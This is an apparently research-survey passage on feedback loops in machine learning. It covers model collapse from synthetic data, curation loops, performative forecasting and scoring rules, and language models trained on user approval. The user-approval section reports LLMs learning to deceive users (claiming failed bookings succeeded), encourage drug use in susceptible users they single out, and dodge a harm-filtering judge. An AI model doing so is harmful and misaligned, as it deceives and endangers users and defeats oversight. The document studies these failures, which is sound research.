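Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, separated these effects in image models and compared three kinds of training set:

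| Training set after the first round | Result |
|---|---|
| Generated images only | Quality or variety declined within five generations |
| Generated images and a fixed real set | The same decline, but slower |
| Generated images and fresh real images | No continuing decline, given enough fresh images |

Handwritten digits became illegible by the tenth generation with random sampling, but stayed legible and lost nearly all their variety when sampling favoured typical images. Favouring typical samples makes variety disappear faster, as a bell curve refitted to its own samples shows. With 100 random samples per round, the curve's variance typically shrinks by about 1% each round. If the sampler also cuts the variance to 80% of its value to get more typical samples, the variance shrinks by about 20% each round.

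### Replacing data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most earlier studies discarded old data after each round, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the original data was synthetic. Each model then generated a new set of the same size. The next models predicted test stories from TinyStories less well when the researchers replaced the old data with the new set, but equally well or better when they added the new set to the old data.

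The growing collection also gave later models more data. To check whether the extra data explained the result, the researchers trained models on generated data alone and increased the amount at the same rate. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories mattered.

Linear regression shows why. In each round, the generated outcomes equal the last model's predictions plus new noise. If these outcomes replace the old data, each refit adds the full effect of the noise. If they join the old data, the batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total. Its noise moves the fit $1/i$ as far and adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The total is then

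$$1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots < \tfrac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first model's error, however many rounds follow. The table gives approximate errors as multiples of the first model's error.

| Round | Replace | Replace with a growing generated set | Accumulate | Same total amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

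Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only an error that grows without limit as collapse, so accumulation prevents it. Alemohammad and colleagues count any growing distance from the real data, so a rise from 1 to 1.63 qualifies. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the error with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. After 100 rounds, the error with accumulation is about 160 times as high, which is a poor result by that standard.

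*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is consistent with the bound under accumulation, because error can stay bounded without falling as the dataset grows.

Accumulation also worked less well on images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and the models stopped generating details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

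A fixed real set can be enough if it makes up a large enough share of every training set. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that retraining is stable near the best available model when

$$m\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac12,$$

where $m$ is the number of generated samples per real one and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the best available model and the real data. The constants $L$ and $\alpha$ describe the shape of the training objective. Even with a perfect model, this allows fewer than one generated sample for every two real ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, relaxed the condition to $m < \alpha/(2L\varepsilon)$, provided $L\varepsilon < \alpha$. If $L\varepsilon/\alpha$ is 0.1, the limit rises from 0.45 generated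 samples per real one to 5.

These limits assume unlimited samples and a constant share of real data. Alemohammad and colleagues saw the quality of generated face images decline even though they kept a fixed set of real images, but the pool of generated images in that experiment grew every round, so the share of real images kept falling.

### How much fresh data is enough?

Hardt applies the stable-signal theory to language models and lets the generated share $\lambda_t$ change from round to round. The fraction of the starting model's error that remains is then the product of all the generated shares so far. The error disappears if one round uses only fresh data, and it tends to zero if the fresh shares $1-\lambda_t$ add up to infinity.

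The fresh share can therefore shrink, but not too quickly. With fresh shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only $1/(t+1)$ of the error remains after $t$ rounds. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

Keeping all the old generated text slows the correction. The current model already matches the pool it was fitted to, so adding its samples leaves the pool's distribution unchanged. Only the new real text changes it, and each round's real text is a smaller share of the growing pool. If each round adds $r$ units of real text and $g$ units of generated text, Hardt shows that the error after $t$ rounds falls in proportion to $t^{-r/(r+g)}$.

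Suppose 10% of the new text in each round is real. The error halves in about seven rounds if the trainer trains only on the fresh text and the latest model's samples, but if the trainer also keeps all the earlier text, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

Accumulating data thus helps in the regression example but hurts in Hardt's calculation. The regression has no fresh data after the first round, so the main problem is new noise, which a large pool dilutes. Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data, so there is no noise, and the only problem is that a large pool preserves old errors. Real training has both problems, so a developer can't determine how much old data to keep from either result alone.

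Generated samples can make a model more accurate because they carry information from earlier fresh data. Suppose a trainer estimates an item's share by counting, with 100 fresh samples per round. Adding 100 random samples from the latest model each round eventually makes the estimate as accurate as one from about 150 fresh samples. Adding 900 makes it as accurate as one from about 191. Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulations with bell curves. But when the sampler favoured typical outputs, generated data helped only up to a certain amount and did harm beyond it.

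Fresh data can't remove an error that training introduces in every round. If each round adds an error of size $e$ in the same direction, the total settles at $e/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of generated data. The total is about $1.1e$ with 10% generated data and $10e$ with 90%. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that one such error causes the type of model used for images to drift from the real data, even with fresh samples in every round. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the output distribution stayed stable with 90% fresh data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

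### When people choose what to keep

People rarely post everything a model produces. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images per prompt, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects those that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues model this choice as a user picking one of $K$ sampled outputs, choosing each output $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is its reward. The next model trains on the chosen outputs.

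With $K = 2$, each round multiplies an output's probability by twice its win rate against the model's own samples. Retraining on people's choices is therefore a form of the win-rate training in the previous section, even if nobody computes a reward. Suppose a model draws in two styles equally often, and users prefer style A in 60% of mixed pairs. Style A's share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 60% after two, and 89% after ten.

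As $K$ grows, the update approaches multiplying each probability by $e^{r(y)}$ and rescaling. After $t$ rounds, the policy is proportional to $P_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$. This is the optimum under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/t$, so each round of retraining has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any $K \geq 2$, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, provided the starting model gives those outputs some probability. Outputs tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions, and the probability of all others goes to zero. Each round raises the average of $e^r$ by at least a fixed multiple of the variance of $e^r$, so the model improves while its outputs differ in reward, and those differences eventually vanish.

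One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and a filter kept 2,500 for the next round of training. When the filter favoured airplanes, the model came to produce almost nothing else. When it favoured images that a classifier found easy to label, the class shares also became uneven, although the rule didn't mention any class, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

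Mixing in real data limits this effect. In the two-style example, if the real images are evenly split, style A settles at about 55% when half of the training data is real and at 79% when a tenth is real. On CIFAR-10, with two real images for every filtered one, the class shares stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the real data is at most $-\ln(1-m(K-1))$, where $m$ is the number of selected samples per real one. With four images per choice ($K=4$), this bound holds only if selected images make up less than a quarter of the training set.

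Training on selected outputs can also push a model towards bad ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies people who deliberately select bad outputs, and finds that a limited amount of real data is not enough to stop them from steering the model.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when users' preferences move towards the average of what the model shows them. The outputs that users like best come to dominate the model's output if preferences are fixed, but if preferences change and there is no real data in training, any output with distinct features can dominate as long as the model and its users start close enough to it. This happens because users come to prefer whatever the model produces most.

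With enough reference data, training reaches the same equilibrium wherever it starts. The guarantee is very conservative, though. Even if users choose the best possible output over the worst in only 88% of pairs, the sensitivity bound in the proof guarantees convergence only when generated data makes up less than 1% of the training set. The two-style example, with fixed preferences, converges with far more generated data. Wei and colleagues also propose an algorithm that chooses the reference data and its share of the training set to preserve a required level of variety at the lowest cost.

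### Misleading error bars

Someone who trains a model on generated data can also overestimate how much evidence they have. In the example with 100 fresh and 900 generated samples per round, the estimate is as accurate as one from 191 fresh samples. Treating all 1,000 samples as independent real observations would give a standard error 2.3 times too small. For a common item, a nominal 95% confidence interval would then contain the true share only about 61% of the time.

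Gao and colleagues' method for tracking inherited errors also applies to such loops. They tested it on a system that routes prompts to language models and learns from the responses its own choices produce. Ordinary confidence regions were accurate for the best router on the latest data, but they could fail to contain the stable point far more often than their stated error rate, and more rounds of retraining don't fix this.

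The method can also combine a small labelled sample with predictions on unlabelled data, which helps when reliable human feedback is expensive. The theory requires a strongly convex loss, so it suits a simple router better than a whole language model.

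## When does training reward a model for influencing what it is scored on?

A platform that predicts which articles people will click can improve its accuracy by learning more about its readers or by making them easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes. An accuracy score rewards both equally. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. The concern is that a learner will improve its score through a shift its designers didn't intend.

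### When a learner acts on the incentive

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. They call it revealed if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if not. A recommender that learns from one click at a time has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers. This incentive is usually hidden because each update treats the current readership as fixed, much as a fixed-reward gradient treats the reward.

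They built two small tests to see which algorithms reveal such incentives. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first is fixed at 0 on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, because each update pulls the predictions towards the current targets, which average 0.

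In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −0.5. The algorithm's objective includes only the current round's reward, so a learner that ignores its effect on the future should defect, and the learner did so under ordinary policy-gradient training.

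The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many learners now failed both tests, although each was still trained on the same loss or reward. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more common.

In the dilemma, an ordinary training step compares actions within a round, where defection always earns 0.5 more, while the outer loop compares whole learners. A learner that has cooperated for several rounds earns 0 per round and a habitual defector earns −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. This can happen even when the outer loop copies after every round, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round.

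That correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, mostly repeats its last move. It therefore estimates the value of cooperating mainly from rounds that followed cooperation, which makes cooperating look better than it is within a single round. Q-learning failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs, though only from starting conditions the researchers chose to make failure possible.

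Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in topics the recommender showed them, and the types that liked its top choices used the service more. Readers' interests would therefore shift even without selection, and the experiment tested whether selection would increase the shift. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, selection, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps, raised accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those under selection caused more shift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

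The proposed remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer helps the first learner survive selection. In both small tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level without an outer loop, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time with a population of ten and copying after every step. In the recommender simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under selection. The copies had developed different readerships by then, so a recommender suited to one might not suit the next.

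Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence. It might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. It might also train on historical data, which its predictions could not affect, and generalise in an unintended way once they can affect outcomes. The toy experiments of Krueger and colleagues support the concern about selection but don't test these other routes.

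### Forecasts that change the outcome

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask what a forecaster would report if it did take its whole influence into account. A scoring rule assigns a score based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if reporting your true belief gives the best expected score when the forecast can't affect the outcome, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score. For an event with two possible outcomes, a forecast $p$ and a true chance $q$, its expected value is

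$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 - 2(p-q)^2.$$

As with the squared loss in the coin example, the last term penalises inaccuracy and the first two measure how predictable the event is. A forecaster whose forecast changes $q$ can therefore gain by pushing $q$ towards 0 or 1.

Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the chance of a run becomes

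$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A fixed point is a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it, so that $f(p) = p$. Here $f$ has three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table includes these and the two forecasts of complete certainty, 0 and 1.

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance | Predictability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.851 | 0.013 | 0.838 |
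| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

Honest forecasts score the same whether a run is unlikely or nearly certain. The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, which is slightly dishonest and does the most damage to the bank.

Starting from an honest forecast, a small exaggeration usually raises the expected score, because the gain from making the outcome more predictable grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the penalty for inaccuracy grows with its square. For example, raising the forecast from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the actual chance of a run by about 0.0062. Predictability then goes up by about 0.010, while the penalty for inaccuracy is only about 0.00003. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the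 probability that the best forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

Under the quadratic score, the highest-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 differs from the true chance by the slope of $f$ times the forecast's distance from one half. The exaggerated coin forecast in the section on retraining was therefore off by 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067. Across 948 randomly generated linear responses with five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the highest-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true distribution.

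### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

With two outcomes it can, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest forecast $p$. For any smooth proper rule, the best forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

The numerator $G'$ is how much the forecaster gains from a more favourable outcome, and the denominator $G''$ is how heavily the rule penalises errors. If $G(p) = e^{Kp}$, the ratio $G'/G''$ is $1/K$ for every $p$. With $K = 50$ and a response slope of at most 0.5, the forecast is off by at most 0.01.

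However, the rule penalises some errors far more heavily than others. With $K = 50$, it penalises a small error at a probability of 2/3 about 4,200 times as heavily as the same error at 1/2, so a model trained on this score might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. The rule also favours some honest forecasts over others, such as the one near 0.9 in the bank example. A mirrored version would favour 0.1, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome is better.

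With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Two-outcome forecasts lie on a line, so a steep enough scoring curve can penalise errors all along it. Three-outcome forecasts fill a triangle, so a forecaster can also err towards forecasts whose honest score would be about the same. The penalty for such an error depends on how sharply the lines of equal honest score bend, and a line that crosses most of the triangle can't bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is weak.

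**Training for stability** removes the incentive by holding the outcome distribution fixed during each update. The best forecast is then the chance of a run that the previous forecast produced, so retraining replaces $p$ with $f(p)$. The forecast converges to 0.1 if it starts at 0.59 and to 0.9 if it starts at 0.61. Both final forecasts match the chance of a run that they produce, and neither results from a preference for predictable events. But the starting forecast now largely determines whether the bank fails. If a developer trained many such forecasters and kept those with the highest scores, selection would bring back the preference for predictable outcomes.

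**Scoring only the inaccuracy** has a similar effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) estimates the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces, and gives no credit for an outcome that is easy to predict. Suppose a model forecasts 0.9 in 100 comparable cases and the event happens in 80. The squared gap between 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.01, and subtracting 0.0016 for sampling noise leaves an estimate of 0.0084. This works with any number of possible outcomes, provided an honest forecast exists. But it needs at least two observed outcomes under the same conditions, and a single bank either has a run or doesn't. All three honest forecasts in the bank example, including 0.6 and 0.9, would also score equally well.

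Earlier proposals had the forecaster predict what would happen in a world that its forecast can't affect. In the bank example, it would estimate the chance of a run if nobody read the newspaper, but that estimate may be wrong once people do.

### Forecasts for a decision-maker

If a forecast affects the outcome only through somebody's decision, the forecaster can predict what would happen under each possible decision. An honest answer then always exists, because the forecast no longer changes the quantity it describes. Boeken and colleagues show that a dishonest forecast can still score better. Suppose one treatment works half the time and another works a quarter of the time, and a doctor picks whichever has the better forecast. With honest forecasts, the doctor picks the first treatment, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first treatment a 20% chance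 of working, the doctor picks the second, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected error falls to 0.19.

Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. An outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the doctor towards it. Suppose both forecast 20% for the better treatment when the true chance is 50%. If one switches to 50%, a doctor who goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment picks the better one. The honest forecaster's expected error is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one's expected reward is 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and both forecasters are honest about it.

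The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments relax this assumption slightly by drawing two different predictions from the same network, in a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training that rewarded influence made the predictions less accurate across all actions, and the benefit to the decision-maker stopped growing early. With competition, accuracy and benefit both kept improving, and manipulation that a model had already learned decreased. Both forecasters came from one model in a simulated world, so the results provide little evidence about separate models with different information.

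Another option is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. This aligns its incentives with the decision-maker's, but somebody has to specify in advance how good each outcome would be.

### Learning from users' approval

When a model trains on its users' reactions, the people it influences also supply its reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, talk with simulated users in repeated rounds, and in each round fine-tuned it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

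Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. As a counsellor, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in people who wanted approval for it. As a booking assistant, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error. When people asked whether to try something risky, it left out the dangers. It also began to agree with extreme political views.

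In a further test of the counsellor, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

Hiding a policy's effects on its future data would not stop it from learning to influence the users who rate it. If each user's reaction to a given reply stays the same throughout training, the objective is ordinary expected reward, and a harmful reply that influences users to rate it highly has a high fixed reward. The influence happens within a conversation, before the user gives the rating, so a policy trained with updates that treat rewards as constants learns it as readily as any other behaviour.

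Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was.
- Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to notice.

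Benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training on user ratings. In the 2% test, the difference from the original model disappeared.

All the users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. The researchers call the set-up for risky choices unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn in training when such users exist, but not how common such users are or how strongly real people would react.

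Meta has published a test with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji, then added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave at least a million prompts to each of three versions of a chatbot:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
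|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. This failure is much milder than those in the simulations, and Han and colleagues don't report any targeting of vulnerable people. But it shows that a model can collect more approval from real users while becoming less helpful. Limiting the weight to 0.1 avoided the repeated goodbyes but lost about two thirds of the gain in hearts.

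Paid annotators offer some protection because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply. It can exploit weaknesses that annotators share but can't target the most susceptible individuals. However, annotators may not want what users want. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in Meta's social chatbots. Annotators' preferences provided the main reward, while predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up served only to choose examples for fine-tuning.

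There is still an outer loop, in which the developer chooses between versions of the model. Nie and colleagues refined their model over 15 generations and tested each new public version on users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth. A developer who keeps whichever version people use most could favour one that makes them more dependent on it, even if no single training step rewards dependence. We can't tell from the engagement figures whether people became more dependent on the chatbot or simply enjoyed it more.

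To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure what happens to the people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. It tracks how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change. Some of the decisions have real stakes. Such a study could still miss a model that targets only a few people. If 2% of the population is susceptible, a random sample of 100 participants has a 13% chance of including no susceptible people.

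## What can go wrong when each single answer looks acceptable?

Most tests of a language model grade one answer at a time. A model can pass such a test even if it gives everyone the same answer or behaves badly in a team. Training on sets of answers creates another problem, because a bad answer can get credit for the good ones sampled with it.

### Bad answers that share the credit

The polychromic objective multiplies a group's average reward by its diversity. Suppose a trainer scores groups of three answers, with a reward of 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. In the last column, only good answers count towards diversity.

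| Group | Average reward | Share of distinct answers | Score | Score if only good answers add diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one good answer | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two copies and one bad answer | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Two copies and a different good answer | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Replacing a duplicate with a bad answer raises the score from 0.33 to 0.44. If the model can give only one good and one bad answer, and gives the good one with probability $g$, the expected score is $\tfrac23 g - \tfrac13 g^3$. This peaks at $g \approx 0.82$, so the optimal policy gives the bad answer about 18% of the time.

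The incentive weakens when the model has more good answers. If it splits its outputs evenly between two good answers, adding another good sample to a pair scores 0.58 on average, and adding a bad one scores 0.56. In groups of four, however, the bad answer again scores higher, at 0.52 versus 0.47. The danger is therefore greatest for prompts with only one acceptable kind of reply, such as a request for help hurting someone.

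Orney and colleagues want failed answers to be able to earn credit in this way because a program that uses a promising method may fail its first tests, and they want the model to keep trying that method. But the formula treats a promising failure and a harmful reply alike if both have zero reward. This effect on safety follows from the formula, but their experiments cover only maths and number puzzles and don't test it.

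The best safeguard is to count diversity only among acceptable answers. Replacing a good answer with a bad one then lowers the average reward and can't increase diversity, so it always lowers the overall score. The drawback is that promising failures no longer get extra credit for being different. The trainer also still needs a checker that detects harm, because any harmful reply it accepts can earn that credit.

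Pass@k doesn't have this problem. Orney and colleagues show that if a correct answer has probability $p$, a wrong answer's advantage in a group of $n$ is $-p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is never positive. SetPO's additive bonus does reward unusual wrong answers, but whether they gain overall depends on how heavily the trainer weights the bonus.

### Correct answers with little variety

A test that checks only correctness can't detect that a model has stopped using most of the correct answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench to measure this, using problems that each have many valid solutions. Its checker reports whether an answer is right and which solution it uses. The main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions.

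Seven leading models answered 99.1% of the problems in the first three difficulty levels correctly, but their average diversity was only 0.23. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters scored 0.57, although it answered only 27.3% of its problems correctly. One task was to colour the points of a network so that connected points had different colours. On this task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 attempts right (eight per problem), but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring.

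More sampling recovered only some of the missing solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Python problems had several hundred valid outputs on average, but the model produced only between one and four different ones.

The diversity of Qwen2.5-3B's answers fell after reinforcement learning in 14 of 15 before-and-after comparisons, which covered three training methods and five types of problem. This is good evidence that such training can reduce variety in a small model. The tests of the leading models include no such comparison, so they don't show what caused the lack of variety there.

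One remedy stores one correct example of each solution the model finds during training. The model then practices all the stored examples equally, so a solution it found once gets as much practice as one it found a hundred times. This improved both accuracy and diversity across three small models. The method needs a checker that can tell solutions apart, which is much harder to build for essays or advice.

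### Are different models giving the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one case, two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto word for word.

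Any two answers to one prompt share a topic, so these scores should be compared with scores for same-prompt answers that express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The excess similarity is real but much smaller than a comparison with responses to unrelated prompts suggests.

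Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters of responses, time as a river and time as a weaver. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver, and many rarer metaphors also appeared. The two-cluster description was wrong, but one metaphor still dominated. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a common human choice.

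Comparisons with people suggest that this isn't the whole explanation:

- *Human diversity fuels collective creativity* (2026) had models write metaphors while imitating the study's human participants, using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group.
- *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how they structured their answers.
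- *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites a test that asks for words as unrelated as possible. More than 90% of the models' response sets included "ocean".

Changing the prompt is a simple remedy that can make one idea less dominant, but the evidence that it adds new ideas is weak. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

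### How large a sample does an audit need?

Measuring how much a model's answers vary requires sampling the same prompt repeatedly. Asking 10,000 questions once each would measure accuracy precisely but not how much the answers to any one question vary. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5, though this is a second-hand report of one system.

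The required sample size depends on what the auditor wants to learn. These figures assume independent samples:

| Purpose of the audit | Approximate number of answers |
|---|---|
| Estimate a share near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence | 385 |
| Estimate the same share to within 1 percentage point | 9,600 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% between two model versions | 435 from each version |
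| Have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers | 3,000 |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers | 3 million |

A few samples can show that one answer dominates, but confirming that a rare behaviour is absent takes thousands or millions. An auditor who knows which inputs are likely to trigger the behaviour can use fewer. For the manipulation experiments in the previous section, the auditor would test many descriptions of susceptible users instead of sampling users at random.

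Repeated answers to one prompt are also a poor substitute for more prompts, especially when the model varies its answers little. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model recommends surgery, and collects 50 answers to each of 20 patient descriptions. If the correlation between answers to the same description is 0.9, the 1,000 answers estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 22 independent answers would.

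### The same advice for everyone

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Because so many people write to it, Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

Anthropic gives the example of someone asking which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can probably explain which chemicals to keep apart. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making such a gas. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm people, and should help with other tasks even if most senders mean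 harm, because they can do little damage or the answer helps the remaining users enough.

The exercise is an expected-reward calculation. If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, refusing is better only when the harm that sender could do is more than 999 times the benefit to each of the others. The calculation accounts for differences between senders, but it assumes that the value of advice to one person doesn't depend on how many others receive it.

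That assumption fails for a crowded road or a popular investment. In the earlier recommender example, sending a random quarter of users to the crowded option works better than giving everyone the same recommendation. A search for the single best reply to all 1,000 senders would miss this unless it included the option of varying the reply.

Copies can also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, about ten people get bad advice, and the number is very unlikely to exceed 25. If the copies are always wrong together, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so an accuracy test can't distinguish them. The second case is much worse if, for example, hospitals can treat ten patients for a drug error but not 1,000.

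Anthropic discusses this risk using the example of an AI agent that finds apparent evidence of fraud during a task. It warns that the agent's errors can compound or repeat across conversations and be harder to correct than one person's. It therefore wants Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over taking drastic action on its own. It also asks Claude to avoid encouraging a "homogenization of views". These passages state Anthropic's intentions and give no evidence of how often copies of Claude share an error.

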